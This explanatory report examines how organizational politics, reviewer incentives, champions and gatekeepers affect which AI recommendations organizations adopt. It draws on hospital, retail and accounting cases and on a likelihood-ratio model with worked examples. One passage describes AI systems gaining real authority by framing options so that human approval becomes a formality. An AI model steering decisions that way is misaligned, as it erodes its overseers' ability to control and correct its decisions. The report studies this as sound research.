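# How Organizational Politics Filter Which AI Recommendations Get Implemented

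## What happens between an AI recommendation and a decision

Organizations increasingly use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to advise on decisions, such as which hospital patients to check for infection or how much a shop should discount last season's coats. Most of that advice takes effect only if somebody agrees to it and, usually, other people then do some work. Advice that helps the organization may hurt these people's own careers, budgets or reputations. Reviewers may therefore accept or reject advice based on whether they like it, with little regard for whether it is right, even though organizations generally treat human review as a check on quality.

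In this report, a *recommendation* is an AI output that proposes a specific action, which a person may accept, change or reject. Suppose an AI system compares the work of a company's departments and finds that finance and sales each have a team writing almost the same monthly sales report. It recommends closing the sales team and moving its six analysts elsewhere. The chief operating officer has to sign off on this, the head of sales has to release the analysts, and the analysts have to hand over their files. All of them are *reviewers*, meaning people whose consent or effort is needed before a recommendation takes effect. *Adherence* means following a particular recommendation, and an *override* is a reviewer's decision to act against one.

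The recommendation is *correct* if closing the team would serve the company's stated goal better than keeping it. Its *palatability* is how welcome it is to its reviewers, whether or not it is correct. The head of sales will probably find it unpalatable because she would lose six staff and finance would gain control of the numbers the board uses to judge her. If she fights it for those reasons, she is engaging in *organizational politics*, in which members of an organization pursue standing, resources or authority where their interests differ from its goals or from one another's. This needn't involve bad faith, since she may sincerely think her team writes the better report. Politics does harm to the extent that it lowers the *likelihood ratio* of review, which is the share of correct recommendations accepted divided by the share of wrong ones accepted.

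### Five stages

An AI recommendation to close a duplicated team takes effect only if the company buys the tool and switches it on, the output reaches someone who can act on it, that person accepts it, and staff carry it out. Failing to buy or switch on the tool blocks every recommendation, while failures at later steps block them one at a time.

Most organizations have moved beyond buying AI to using it. Yalcinkaya and Bidwell (2026), who reviewed 197 scholarly articles on AI adoption, cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 88% of organizations regularly used AI in at least one business function, though most were still running pilots.

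Organizations can take a surprisingly long time to start using AI tools after funding them. In 2023 England's National Health Service (NHS) put £21 million into AI tools for reading chest scans at 66 hospital trusts, with clinical use due to begin that December. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025), in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, found the tools running in 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025. The delays had mostly routine causes: losing bidders challenged the contract awards, regional networks had no power to sign contracts for their member trusts, local computer systems differed, and the staff who had to do the preparation were busy with winter patients. Some clinicians also preferred a supplier they already worked with, which might reflect politics or ordinary caution about an unknown product.

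A recommendation can also be delayed or lost before it reaches the person who can act on it. Duke University Hospital runs Sepsis Watch, a machine learning system that estimates every hour which emergency patients are likely to develop sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. A nurse elsewhere in the hospital watches the scores, reads the patient's chart and telephones the senior emergency physician. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with eight of these nurses and seven physicians. Nurses sometimes waited for more test results before calling, although the model was already informative in the first hour. A physician in the middle of a resuscitation might be out of reach for an hour or two, and then had to find the resident and the bedside nurse to pass the message on. Many alerts can be lost between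 the system and the physician. In one children's intensive care unit, according to *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening*, 895 automated alerts led to 503 completed nurse checks, and the nurse shared the concern in only 40 of those. It isn't clear from these counts whether the nurses or the alerts were right.

A company can adopt an AI tool without its managers following the tool's recommendations. Managers at the fashion retailer Zara used a system that recommended clearance prices, but they often set other prices. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studies those deviations. Figures on AI use in companies nearly always describe adoption, and even these can mislead. *When Less Is More* (2026) examines a firm that rewarded employees for how often they queried an AI assistant. Employees gamed the target substantially,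 and the researchers could not observe whether anyone used the answers.

The last stage is execution, where a recommendation can fail even after everyone has formally agreed to it. In 1975 the Golden Triangle Corporation, a chemical and energy manufacturer, installed a central accounting system. The system involved no AI and gave no advice, but it needed the divisions' accountants to cooperate. One division kept its manual ledgers alongside the new system, at twice the effort, and insisted that the ledgers were right whenever the two disagreed. *Power, Politics and MIS Implementation* (Markus, 1980) reports that this lasted two years, until someone carried the ledgers away. The head of sales could resist more gently, by renaming her team "customer insight" and leaving its work as it was.

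### Formal and real authority

The chief operating officer has the formal right to decide whether the team closes, but may not control the decision in practice. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), the standard economic account of this gap, distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The gap comes from information. In the paper's model, a superior and a subordinate each spend effort to learn which of several projects is worth doing. If the superior learns enough, she picks the project she prefers. If she doesn't, she approves whatever the subordinate proposes. This is rational because his proposals are on average better than doing nothing, and a blind choice of her own might be worse. He proposes the project that suits him, perhaps because it helps his career or takes less work.

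Write E for the chance that the superior is informed, e for the chance that the subordinate is, B for the value to her of her favourite project, and α for how far his favourite serves her too. Her expected gain, before the cost of her own inquiries, is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B.

An invented example shows how much control a superior can lose. She informs herself about one decision in five (E = 0.2), her subordinate knows his field nine times in ten (e = 0.9), and the two want the same project 60% of the time (α = 0.6). Out of 100 decisions, she makes 20 herself and approves his recommendation in 72. In the simplest version of the model, with only two projects worth considering, about 29 of those 72 are projects she would not have chosen had she known more. In the remaining eight decisions, neither knows enough to act. Overload, urgency and splitting oversight among several superiors all lower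 E further. The model also predicts that a subordinate whose interests diverge sharply from his superior's will withhold information that would make her inquiries easier. The head of sales, for example, knows who actually reads her team's report but has little reason to tell anyone.

An AI system gives the executive a second source of information. This should raise E and shrink the division head's real authority, but it may not, because the system draws on data the division supplies. Markus lists inaccurate data among the ways people defeat systems they dislike, along with following a system's rules while circumventing their purpose. Someone like the head of sales, who can stall the closure without a formal veto, is a gatekeeper. Getting past her may take a champion, a person who draws on their own standing to get an innovation used.

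Real authority can also shift to an AI system. *Formal and Real Authority* concerned people, but *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) extends its reasoning to AI systems that list the options and frame the trade-offs, leaving managers little to do but sign. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that approval is substantive only if the person approving can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and actually override the recommendation. A signature on the closure order is therefore weak evidence about who decided. It may have been the officer, the head of sales who briefed him, or the system, which never listed merging the two teams as an option.

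### Ordinary reasons for saying no

People often reject advice for reasons unrelated to politics, such as having too many alerts to review. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* reports that 67 of 80 surveyed trainee doctors found their hospital's sepsis alert, or the advisory tool attached to it, unhelpful. Three quarters of the 67 said the tools often fired for patients who clearly did not have sepsis. About two thirds said there were too many alerts, and slightly more said the right orders were usually already in place. These reasons are self-reported, and few people volunteer that they ignored an alert to avoid looking unsure, but the complaints are specific enough to be hard to dismiss as excuses.

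Recommendations also go unused because staff lack time, as the unreachable physicians at Duke illustrate, and because of habit. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca connect managers' distrust of recommendation tools with a bias toward the status quo. People also tend to discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make a few mistakes, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) contrast this with the opposite failing, automation bias, which is accepting a machine's advice without adequate checking.

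Reviewers sometimes override a recommendation because they know more than the system does, and review is meant to allow this. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) describes a field experiment at a car-parts retailer. The results suggest that merchants' information advantage over the forecasting system was greater when the system had little sales history for a product.

### Telling politics from the rest

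A reason is political if the decision would change when the reviewer's own stake in standing, resources or authority changed but the evidence stayed the same. Overwork doesn't count, because a nurse with no free minutes would still have none if the hospital promised her a promotion. A reviewer who would approve the closure once her own budget was safe is acting politically, whatever reasons she gives.

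Researchers can sometimes run this test. In the field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers relied less on AI advice when an evaluator who could affect their contracts could see them using it. The reverse test holds the stakes fixed and changes what people see. Zara managers followed the algorithm's recommendations more after small changes to the information they were shown, with no structural change to the algorithm itself, according to the UCLA Anderson Review. This suggests that habit and presentation were responsible, though managers may also take a screen that puts revenue first as a sign of what headquarters will reward.

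Outside experiments, the test is a thought experiment and can be awkward to apply. Suppose a nurse sees a sepsis alert and thinks it is probably right, but doesn't call because the senior doctor dislikes the tool. If the nurse would call if the doctor could never find out who raised the alarm, the reason was political, even though only a working relationship was at stake. If the nurse takes the doctor's dislike as a sign that the tool is often wrong, the nurse would stay silent even if anonymous, out of deference to someone better informed. The Duke interviews contain both attitudes. One nurse expected that telling physicians who didn't know the nurses to start antibiotics "wouldn't go down too well"; another did not argue because the physician knows the patient and the nurse sees only a screen. Data & Society, a research institute, describes nurses in the same programme asking after physicians'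 well-being to gauge their moods, which makes sense only if they thought physicians might respond better to the same alert when in a good mood. The physicians' own distrust had a technical basis, since they had seen false alarms and missed cases. A physician's honest doubt can therefore give a nurse a political reason to stay silent, so the test has to be applied to each reviewer separately.

In the second case, unusually, accepting the AI's alert looks more likely to have been political than overriding it. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, was told by a charge nurse to give intravenous fluids to an elderly woman whom the hospital's AI system had flagged for sepsis. Hart had noticed a dialysis catheter, feared that the fluid would end up in her lungs, and refused. A physician stepped in and ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid. Scientific American's *AI enters the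 exam room* describes the case largely from Hart's side, and in its account his refusal looked like defiance. But he had personal reasons to comply and would hardly have complied without them, so his override counts as non-political. The charge nurse's acceptance of the alert is harder to classify. It was political if the order came from fear of blame for departing from protocol, but not if it came from trust in the protocol.

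In the third case, the reviewer has a personal stake in the outcome but also a valid objection. Golden Triangle's new system moved control of financial data from divisional accountants to corporate ones. The divisional accountants complained that it was slow and unreliable. Markus reasoned that if technical faults caused the resistance, repairing them should end it. The company had fixed most of them by March 1978, but the resistance was still there about a year later, and Markus attributes it to the loss of power. This is good evidence against the technical explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because the repairs Markus describes did not address another of the accountants' complaints. They said that to get profit reports from the new system they would have to code every transaction against a thousand commodity codes, while their old system produced the reports with no extra work. A proper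 test would be to give the accountants back control of the data, keep the thousand codes, and see whether they still objected.

Even a clear result would identify only the motive for an objection. If the head of sales drops her objection as soon as she is offered a bigger division, it was political, but her claim that her team catches errors finance misses could still be true. The company would have to check whether her team does catch them.

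### What executives say

Executives tend to blame the organization. For *Overcoming the Organizational Barriers to AI Adoption*, Li, Zhu and Hua (2025) surveyed more than 100 top executives and conducted over two dozen interviews across industries. Returns on AI had fallen below expectations for 45% of the executives and exceeded them for 10%. The most significant barriers were organizational rather than technical, and Li and colleagues sort them into people, processes and politics. Under politics, the Harvard Business School AI Institute's summary, *The People, Processes, and Politics of AI ROI*, mentions managers much like the head of sales, whose influence depends on headcount and who may quietly block automation that would shrink their teams.

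This evidence comes from surveys and interviews, and it records what executives believe. It doesn't count correct recommendations that managers blocked, and much of it concerns whether staff use AI at all, not whether they follow a particular recommendation. An executive who backed a disappointing system also has some reason to blame middle managers rather than the technology.

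## The argument that review selects for palatability

Even if executives are right that politics blocks AI recommendations, it doesn't follow that politics blocks the correct ones in particular. A stronger argument starts from the same complaint and concludes that review does not favour correct advice at all:

1. Whether reviewers accept a recommendation depends on whether it has a champion, who will get credit for it and whose turf it touches.
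2. Champions, credit and turf are unrelated to whether the recommendation is correct, or they favour wrong recommendations over correct ones.
3. So review selects recommendations for palatability and not for correctness.

The claim that acceptance depends on politics is easier to defend. MIT Sloan Management Review's *AI on the Front Lines* points out that senior managers used to set protocols, which front-line staff then interpreted case by case. An AI tool can recommend an action in each case and record whether staff took it, which gives managers and other departments some control over decisions that staff used to make. A doctor may resent such a tool even when it is right about the patient. Li and colleagues add another motive for resistance, the fear of being replaced.

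### What the conclusion needs

Politics could influence every decision in a company without making review useless. A teacher who gives extra marks for neat handwriting is biased, but may still give better essays higher marks. Similarly, a manager may favour advice that suits her department but also advice that is right.

The conclusion follows if two conditions hold. First, reviewers respond only to palatability, so a correct recommendation has no advantage over a wrong one that is equally welcome. Second, correct advice is no more welcome, on average, than wrong advice. Evidence that politics influences acceptance doesn't establish either condition.

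Correct advice is arguably often less welcome than incorrect advice. People inside a company have usually made the improvements that suit everybody, so those left for an AI system to find may be the ones somebody has a reason to resist. The finance department could have noticed the duplicated sales report years ago and decided that raising it wasn't worth a fight.

But there are also reasons to expect the opposite. The head of sales has selfish reasons to dislike a plan that would overload her team, but the overload also makes the plan likely to fail, so her dislike is some evidence about whether the plan is correct. A champion who will answer for the results also has a reason to pick a recommendation that works.

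Research on politics among executives doesn't settle the matter, but it counts against a general rule that politics makes decisions worse. Shepherd, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2019), in *Political Behavior Does Not (always) Undermine Strategic Decision-Making*, studied 117 strategic decisions, a category that includes mergers and entry into new markets. Most of the earlier work they review found that politics did make decisions worse, because executives withheld or distorted information and promising options were dropped when powerful colleagues disliked them. Other work found that politics could help resolve conflicts and obtain resources for a decision. In their own data, top teams that shared power and worked closely together were better able to limit the damage.

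Showing that politics makes decisions worse is also not enough to support the argument. Politics could turn an excellent filter into a mediocre one and greatly harm the company, and the mediocre filter could still be much better than accepting every recommendation.

### The likelihood ratio of review

If reviewers accept a share *a* of the correct recommendations and a share *b* of the wrong ones, the likelihood ratio of review is *a*/*b*. This ratio measures how much acceptance depends on correctness, whatever the reviewers' motives.

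Doctors use the same measure for diagnostic tests, where it is the share of sick patients who test positive divided by the share of healthy patients who do. It comes with a simple rule, given in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*: the odds after the test equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. For review,

odds that accepted advice is correct = odds that advice was correct before review × *a*/*b*.

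Odds are the chance that a recommendation is correct divided by the chance that it is wrong, so advice that is correct 80% of the time has odds of 4. If an AI system makes *C* correct recommendations and *W* wrong ones, the odds before review are *C*/*W*. If reviewers accept a fraction *a* of the correct recommendations and a fraction *b* of the wrong ones, the odds among accepted recommendations are *aC*/*bW*, which is *C*/*W* times *a*/*b*.

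Accepted advice is correct more often than advice in general if the ratio is above 1, and less often if it is below 1. *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus* notes that the likelihood ratios of medical tests are largely independent of how common the disease is. The ratio is therefore better than the success rate for comparing reviewers who work with good and bad AI systems. The comparison is fair only if the systems' mistakes are about equally easy to spot, and a better system may make subtler mistakes.

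Ratios can be low without any politics. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed ten datasets in which people judged things like skin lesions, suspected deepfakes and the chance that an offender would be rearrested. When a person's first answer differed from the AI's, the person switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and 20% of the time if it was wrong, a ratio of 1.7. The AI was right in about 62% of these disagreements, so by the rule about 73% of the answers people switched to were right. No departments or budgets were at stake, so an organization that finds a ratio of 1.7 among its own reviewers can't assume that politics is the cause.

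Berger and colleagues also separate two reasons why people use advice badly. They follow Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), whose *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* treats oversight as a problem of detecting a signal in noise. The first reason is poor discrimination, meaning people can't tell right advice from wrong. The second is response bias, a general tendency to accept or reject advice whatever its quality. Politics could act through either. A manager who dislikes the AI system itself will reject more of its recommendations overall, but she may still be good at picking out the best ones. The argument about palatability concerns a manager who dislikes particular recommendations because of how they would affect her, and that dislike interferes with discrimination.

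### A thousand recommendations

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 800 are correct. If the company follows every recommendation, 80% of the ones it implements are correct.

Careful reviewers accept 90% of the 800 correct recommendations and 30% of the 200 wrong ones. They therefore accept 720 correct recommendations and 60 wrong ones, so 92.3% of the accepted advice is correct. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Multiplying the prior odds of 4 to 1 by the likelihood ratio of 3 gives odds of 12 to 1, which is a probability of 12/13.

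If the reviewers accept half of the correct recommendations and half of the wrong ones, as they would by tossing a coin, they accept 400 correct and 100 wrong. 80% of the accepted advice is correct, the same as before review, so they have rejected 400 correct recommendations without improving accuracy. This happens if acceptance depends only on politics and politics is unrelated to correctness.

The result is worse when wrong advice is more politically palatable than correct advice. In this example, reviewers accept 80% of palatable recommendations and 20% of unpalatable ones, regardless of correctness, and 45% of correct recommendations and 60% of wrong ones are palatable. Of the 800 correct recommendations, reviewers accept 288 of the 360 palatable ones and 88 of the 440 unpalatable ones, for a total of 376. Of the 200 wrong recommendations, they accept 96 of the 120 palatable ones and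 16 of the 80 unpalatable ones, for a total of 112. The company's accuracy is 77.0%, compared with 80% without reviewers, and it loses more than half of the correct advice.

This result depends on the reviewers paying no attention to correctness. Keep the same recommendations, with the wrong ones still more palatable, but let reviewers look at both things:

| Recommendation | Share accepted | Number accepted |
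|---|---|---|
| Correct and palatable | 95% | 342 of 360 |
| Correct and unpalatable | 70% | 308 of 440 |
| Wrong and palatable | 40% | 48 of 120 |
| Wrong and unpalatable | 10% | 8 of 80 |

Politics heavily influences these reviewers, who are four times as likely to accept a wrong recommendation if they like it. But they accept 650 correct recommendations and 56 wrong ones, so 92.1% of the recommendations they accept are correct, almost the same share as for the careful reviewers. Politics still harms the company, because these reviewers reject 132 unpalatable recommendations that are correct, a few by chance but the rest because they are unpalatable. They also reject 18 correct recommendations that are palatable.

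### When palatability is a useful guide

When reviewers look only at palatability, the effect of their review depends on how palatability overlaps with correctness. The next table keeps their acceptance rates at 80% for palatable advice and 20% for unpalatable advice, and changes only the shares of correct and wrong advice that are palatable.

| Correct advice that is palatable | Wrong advice that is palatable | Likelihood ratio | Accuracy of accepted advice |
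|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4.00 | 94.1% |
| 70% | 30% | 1.63 | 86.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 80.0% |
| 45% | 60% | 0.84 | 77.0% |
| 30% | 70% | 0.61 | 71.0% |

Accuracy rises above 80% whenever correct advice is palatable more often than wrong advice. This can happen even if reviewers aren't trying to find correct advice. Warehouse managers may reject any schedule that requires unpaid overtime purely out of self-interest, but if such schedules also tend to fail in practice, rejecting them improves the company's decisions. The same managers would make its decisions worse if the AI system started identifying warehouses the company doesn't need.

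Palatability is probably a better guide to some recommendations than to others, even within one organization or for one reviewer. It may be a decent guide when a recommendation's drawbacks fall on the people who know the work, but a bad one when the recommendation takes something from those people to benefit everyone else.

Adding reviewers strengthens the effect of the first ones, whether good or bad. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) models organizations in which fallible people screen good and bad projects. If a project needs approval from two people who judge independently, its chance of acceptance is the square of its chance with one reviewer. Two careful reviewers in the example would accept 81% of correct recommendations and 9% of wrong ones, raising the accuracy of accepted recommendations to 97.3%. Sah and Stiglitz show that enough reviewers,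 suitably arranged, could make decisions perfect, though this would use more resources, provided that their decisions are not "purely random (or worse)".

Reviewers who select for palatability can fall under that exception. Suppose two reviewers like the same recommendations and otherwise decide independently. If 45% of correct recommendations and 60% of wrong ones are palatable, the two reviewers together accept 31% of the correct recommendations and 40% of the wrong ones. The share of accepted recommendations that are correct drops from 77.0% with one reviewer to 75.6% with two. Sah and Stiglitz deliberately left incentives out of their model, so their case for extra layers doesn't account for reviewers' incentives to favor palatable advice.

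### Accuracy and harm

The accuracy of accepted advice doesn't measure how much a correct recommendation helps or how much a wrong one hurts. Sah and Stiglitz assign a return to good projects and a loss to bad ones, and the same approach works for AI advice. Suppose following a correct recommendation gains the company 1 unit and following a wrong one loses it *L* units.

Following every recommendation is worth 800 − 200*L*. Following only those the careful reviewers accept is worth 720 − 60*L*. The reviewers reject 80 correct recommendations and 140 wrong ones, which is a net gain if *L* is more than about 0.57. For smaller losses the company would do better without their review, even though it raises accuracy from 80% to 92.3%. If *L* is above 12, the company would do better to ignore the AI system, because even the accepted advice does more harm than good.

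The reviewers with 77.0% accuracy produce 376 − 112*L*, and no value of *L* makes them the best choice. The company does better by following every recommendation if *L* is below 4, and by following none if *L* is above 4. Any reviewers with a likelihood ratio below 1 are likewise never the best choice, as long as every wrong recommendation does equal harm.

Wrong recommendations don't all do equal harm, however, so even a bad filter can help. Suppose that 190 of the 200 wrong recommendations lose 1 unit each and the other ten lose 100 each, perhaps because they would close teams that turn out to be essential. Following everything now loses the company 390 units. Closures are unpopular, so reviewers who select for palatability might refuse all ten of the disastrous recommendations. If they still accept 376 correct recommendations and 112 of the other wrong ones, accuracy is 77.0%, as before,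 but the company gains 264 units.

A reviewer can also raise the accuracy of what he accepts by becoming more reluctant, without judging any better. In a standard signal detection model, a reviewer with a moderate ability to tell right from wrong might accept 69% of correct recommendations and 31% of wrong ones. With the same ability but more reluctance, he might accept 31% and 7%. His likelihood ratio doubles from 2.2 to 4.4, and the accuracy of what he accepts rises from 89.9% to 94.7%. But if a wrong recommendation does as much harm as a correct one does good, the value of his decisions falls from 490 units to 234. The likelihood ratio should therefore always be read together with the share of correct recommendations he accepts.

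The share of correct decisions, counting rejections as well as acceptances, can mislead in a different way. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. Some participants could also see the system's separate assessments based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. When the two agreed, people treated this as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right.

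On those cars, seeing the agreement raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0%, and acceptance of wrong advice from 62.5% to 75.0%. The share of right decisions rose by 3.8 percentage points, because the system was usually right and people followed it more often. But the likelihood ratio fell slightly, from 1.13 to 1.07. The estimates for wrong advice rest on only eight cars, so the fall may not be real, but there was no sign that people got better at catching mistakes. A champion's endorsement could work the same way. If it persuades people to follow a good AI system more often, decisions improve, even if the champion endorses right and wrong recommendations alike.

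### Results that nobody sees

An organization that wants to know its own likelihood ratio will usually lack outcomes for the recommendations it rejected. The company will find out whether closing the duplicated sales team was a mistake if it goes ahead, but not if the head of sales blocks the closure. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name. Medical researchers have long known a version of it called verification bias, which arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis only in the patients they choose to test further. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces this version to work from 1983.

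D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem while advising a company that made very small loans. The company wanted to know whether an AI system would have made better decisions on past applications than its human loan officers. It could use repayment records to check whether the system was right to refuse loans that officers had made. It couldn't check whether the system was right to approve loans that officers had refused, because those loans had no repayment records.

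Success rates among accepted recommendations are especially easy to misread. Suppose 80% of the AI recommendations that a company follows turn out well. The reviewers could be accepting advice at random from a pool that is 80% correct, or screening very well, with a likelihood ratio of 3, from a pool that is only 57% correct. The company can't tell which without knowing something about the advice it rejected.

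Experiments can recover part of what is missing. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decided whether arrested people could go free on a signature or had to post cash bail. In a random subset of hearings, the judge received a recommendation computed from the person's age and criminal history. The judge went against it in 232 of those 948 hearings. In 162 of the 232, the judge accepted a signature where the algorithm recommended cash bail, so the researchers could see whether the person later missed court or committed a crime. In the other 70, the judge demanded cash where the algorithm recommended a signature, and nobody knows what those people would have done if they had only had to sign.

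Randomization helps because hearings with and without the recommendation should involve nearly the same share of people who would offend if released on a signature. If the researchers see five fewer offences among the people released in one group, there must be about five more would-be offenders among those in that group whom the judge asked for cash. The researchers can estimate whether the recommendations change the judge's error rate, but not the error rate itself. This assumes that people behave the same whether or not the judge saw a recommendation about them. For an algorithm deciding alone, the researchers can only calculate a range, because it would have released some people on a signature whom the judge did not. A company could similarly randomize which managers see an AI system's advice, but to measure the likelihood ratio directly it would need a way to check the advice its managers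 rejected.

### How accepted advice can mislead

Among the recommendations a company has accepted, the popular ones can fail more often than the unpopular ones even when palatability and correctness are unrelated. Finding this pattern would therefore not by itself show that politics favours wrong advice.

*A Synergistic Perspective on Multivariate Computation and Causality in Complex Systems* uses film actors to illustrate collider bias, also called Berkson's paradox. If people can become stars through either talent or good looks, then a star who isn't good-looking probably has talent. The two qualities therefore tend to be negatively correlated among stars, even if they are unrelated in the population.

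Take 1,000 recommendations again, 800 of them correct, but now let exactly half of the correct ones and half of the wrong ones be palatable. Reviewers accept them as follows:

| Recommendation | Share accepted | Number accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and palatable | 95% | 380 of 400 |
| Correct and unpalatable | 85% | 340 of 400 |
| Wrong and palatable | 50% | 50 of 100 |
| Wrong and unpalatable | 10% | 10 of 100 |

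Among the accepted recommendations, 88.4% of the palatable ones are correct, compared with 97.1% of the unpalatable ones. Both kinds were correct 80% of the time before review, so palatable advice was no worse to begin with. The gap arises because reviewers hold unpalatable advice to a stricter standard. The analyst would conclude that politics pushes wrong advice through this company, and she would be partly right, since reviewers accept half of the wrong advice they like. But review is not failing, because it accepts 720 correct and 60 wrong recommendations overall, the same totals as for the careful reviewers with a likelihood ratio of 3.

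Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025) show in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale* that whether the distortion appears depends on how the two causes combine. If palatability multiplies the chance of acceptance by the same factor for correct and wrong advice, the odds ratio between palatability and correctness is the same among accepted recommendations as among all of them. For example, reviewers might accept 90% of the correct advice they like and 45% of the correct advice they dislike, compared with 30% of the wrong advice they like and 15% of the wrong advice they dislike. Palatability then doubles the chance of acceptance for both correct and wrong advice, and 92.3% of accepted advice is correct whether or not it is palatable. In the table above, palatability multiplies the chance of acceptance by five for wrong advice but by only about 1.1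 for correct advice, so palatability and correctness look opposed among accepted recommendations. If palatability helped correct advice proportionally more than wrong advice, palatable recommendations would look better than they are.

Review can make palatability and correctness look opposed among accepted recommendations even when the two are unrelated, but only if reviewers respond to correctness as well as palatability. If reviewers looked only at palatability, it would change the chance of acceptance by the same factor for correct and wrong advice, and the two qualities would still look unrelated.

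## Champions and gatekeepers

How much a recommendation's palatability matters in a real organization depends partly on who promotes it and who can block it. The plan to close the duplicated sales team might go unread in an AI system's output until a champion, such as a finance analyst, takes it from meeting to meeting. Even then, the head of sales could stall it by repeatedly delaying the release of her staff.

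Most research on champions comes from healthcare. *Inside help* (Miech, Rattray and colleagues, 2018) defines a champion as someone inside an organization who is personally committed to a change and works relentlessly for it, even without recognition or pay. Under this definition, a champion is also enthusiastic and personable, with strong convictions. A sponsor, by contrast, is a senior person who supplies money and authority but may never argue for the change. An opinion leader is someone colleagues trust on many matters, but who may be indifferent to this one. A trainer teaches people to use a tool but needn't care whether they use it.

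One person can fill several of these roles, and researchers often don't distinguish clearly between them. Miech and colleagues found studies that called the same person both a champion and an opinion leader in a single sentence. *Training and education provided to local change champions within implementation trials* lists ten labels for people in such roles, including coach, consultant and knowledge broker, and then calls all of these people champions.

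Nothing in the definition requires a champion to be right. People can be enthusiastic, persistent and full of conviction about a bad idea.

### Whether champions make a difference

Miech and colleagues collected 199 articles on champions, and individual studies consistently found that champions helped. But only four used random assignment to decide who would get a champion.

| Setting | What the researchers compared | Result |
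|---|---|---|
| Care homes, Australia | Training staff to detect depression, with a champion and a screening step (3 homes), without them (2), and no training (3) | Homes with champions did better on one outcome and worse on the other |
| Neonatal units, UK | Guidance on preterm babies with a trained volunteer champion (87 units) or without (93) | Units with champions did better on two of four main outcomes |
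| Elementary schools, Canada | An exercise programme with a teacher as champion (3 schools), with an outside facilitator (4), and usual practice (3) | Both kinds of support beat usual practice, with no significant difference between them |
| Hospital work units, Canada | Staff flu vaccination with a champion (23 units) or without (23) | Units with champions vaccinated more staff |

These results are encouraging but modest. The Australian trial added a screening step along with the champion, so it can't separate their effects. In the Canadian schools, an outsider did about as well as a colleague. That is some evidence against requiring champions to be insiders by definition, though ten schools are too few to be conclusive.

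*The effectiveness of champions in implementing innovations in health care* (Santos, Graham and colleagues, 2022) reviews 35 studies that tested champions separately from other ways of promoting a change. Of these, 23 were surveys taken at a single point in time and one was a cluster randomized trial. In five of the seven studies of whole organizations, those with champions used the new practice or technology more. Results were mixed for use by individual clinicians, which 17 studies examined, and for patients' health. In one study, clinicians were markedly less likely to apply a guideline on helping parents stop smoking if their centre had a designated champion. Santos and colleagues conclude that researchers have yet to establish cause and effect.

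Surveys taken at a single point in time can easily make champions look more powerful than they are. A tool that already works well will attract supporters, and staff looking back on a success may remember someone as its champion. A few of the studies that Miech and colleagues reviewed counted a champion as present only if the champion was effective, which comes close to assuming that champions work.

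A champion may also persuade some reviewers but not others. *The effectiveness of champions in implementing innovations in health care* lists a hospital study in which six nurses championed a sepsis programme for four weeks. Nurses followed the screening protocol more often, but physicians were not significantly more likely to start the treatment protocol for patients with severe sepsis. The study covered 120 patients and had no control group, so other changes during that time may have affected the results. Still, the results fit the interviews at Duke, where nurses had trouble getting physicians to act on alerts. An AI recommendation that requires action from both nurses and physicians may need a champion in each profession.

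### Information or enthusiasm

A champion could improve an organization's decisions by knowing which recommendations are good and telling people, or by getting people to act on more recommendations overall. Only the first raises the likelihood ratio of review, which is how many times more likely a good recommendation is to be approved than a bad one.

The research on champions provides little evidence about which of these happens, because it nearly always concerns practices that experts already considered good, such as vaccination or infection control. It measures whether champions increase acceptance of correct advice. To find out whether champions can tell good advice from bad, researchers would also have to study what they do for bad ideas, but hardly anyone appoints a hospital champion for a useless treatment. *A conceptual model to guide research on the activities and effects* notes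 that most studies also record only whether a champion was present, so they can't show what made one effective.

In one study in the review by Santos and colleagues, two champions encouraged mothers with babies in a neonatal intensive care unit to hold them skin to skin. They trained nurses and gave mothers educational videos. After the champions left, the odds that a mother used skin-to-skin care fell by about half. This suggests that their continuing effort mattered, since the nurses might have remembered what they learned and carried on if the champions had mainly supplied information. It isn't strong evidence, because trained nurses may have left too, and each new mother needed to hear the information for the first time.

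As noted earlier, champions who will answer for the results should prefer plans that work, which is a better reason to expect them to screen out some bad recommendations. This holds only if colleagues can see the result and connect it to the champion. Someone who changes jobs every 18 months risks little by championing a three-year reorganization, because they will have left before it is finished.

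Even if champions choose well, there may be too few of them. Suppose that reviewers of the 1,000 recommendations from the previous section, 800 of them correct, accept only those that have a champion. If champions back 30% of the correct recommendations and 10% of the wrong ones, the company accepts 240 correct and 20 wrong. That is 92.3% accuracy, the same as the careful reviewers achieved, but they accepted 720 correct recommendations. If champions choose by enthusiasm alone and back 30% of both kinds, the company accepts 240 correct and 60 wrong. It then loses most of the good advice, and its accuracy is 80%, the same as if it had accepted every recommendation.

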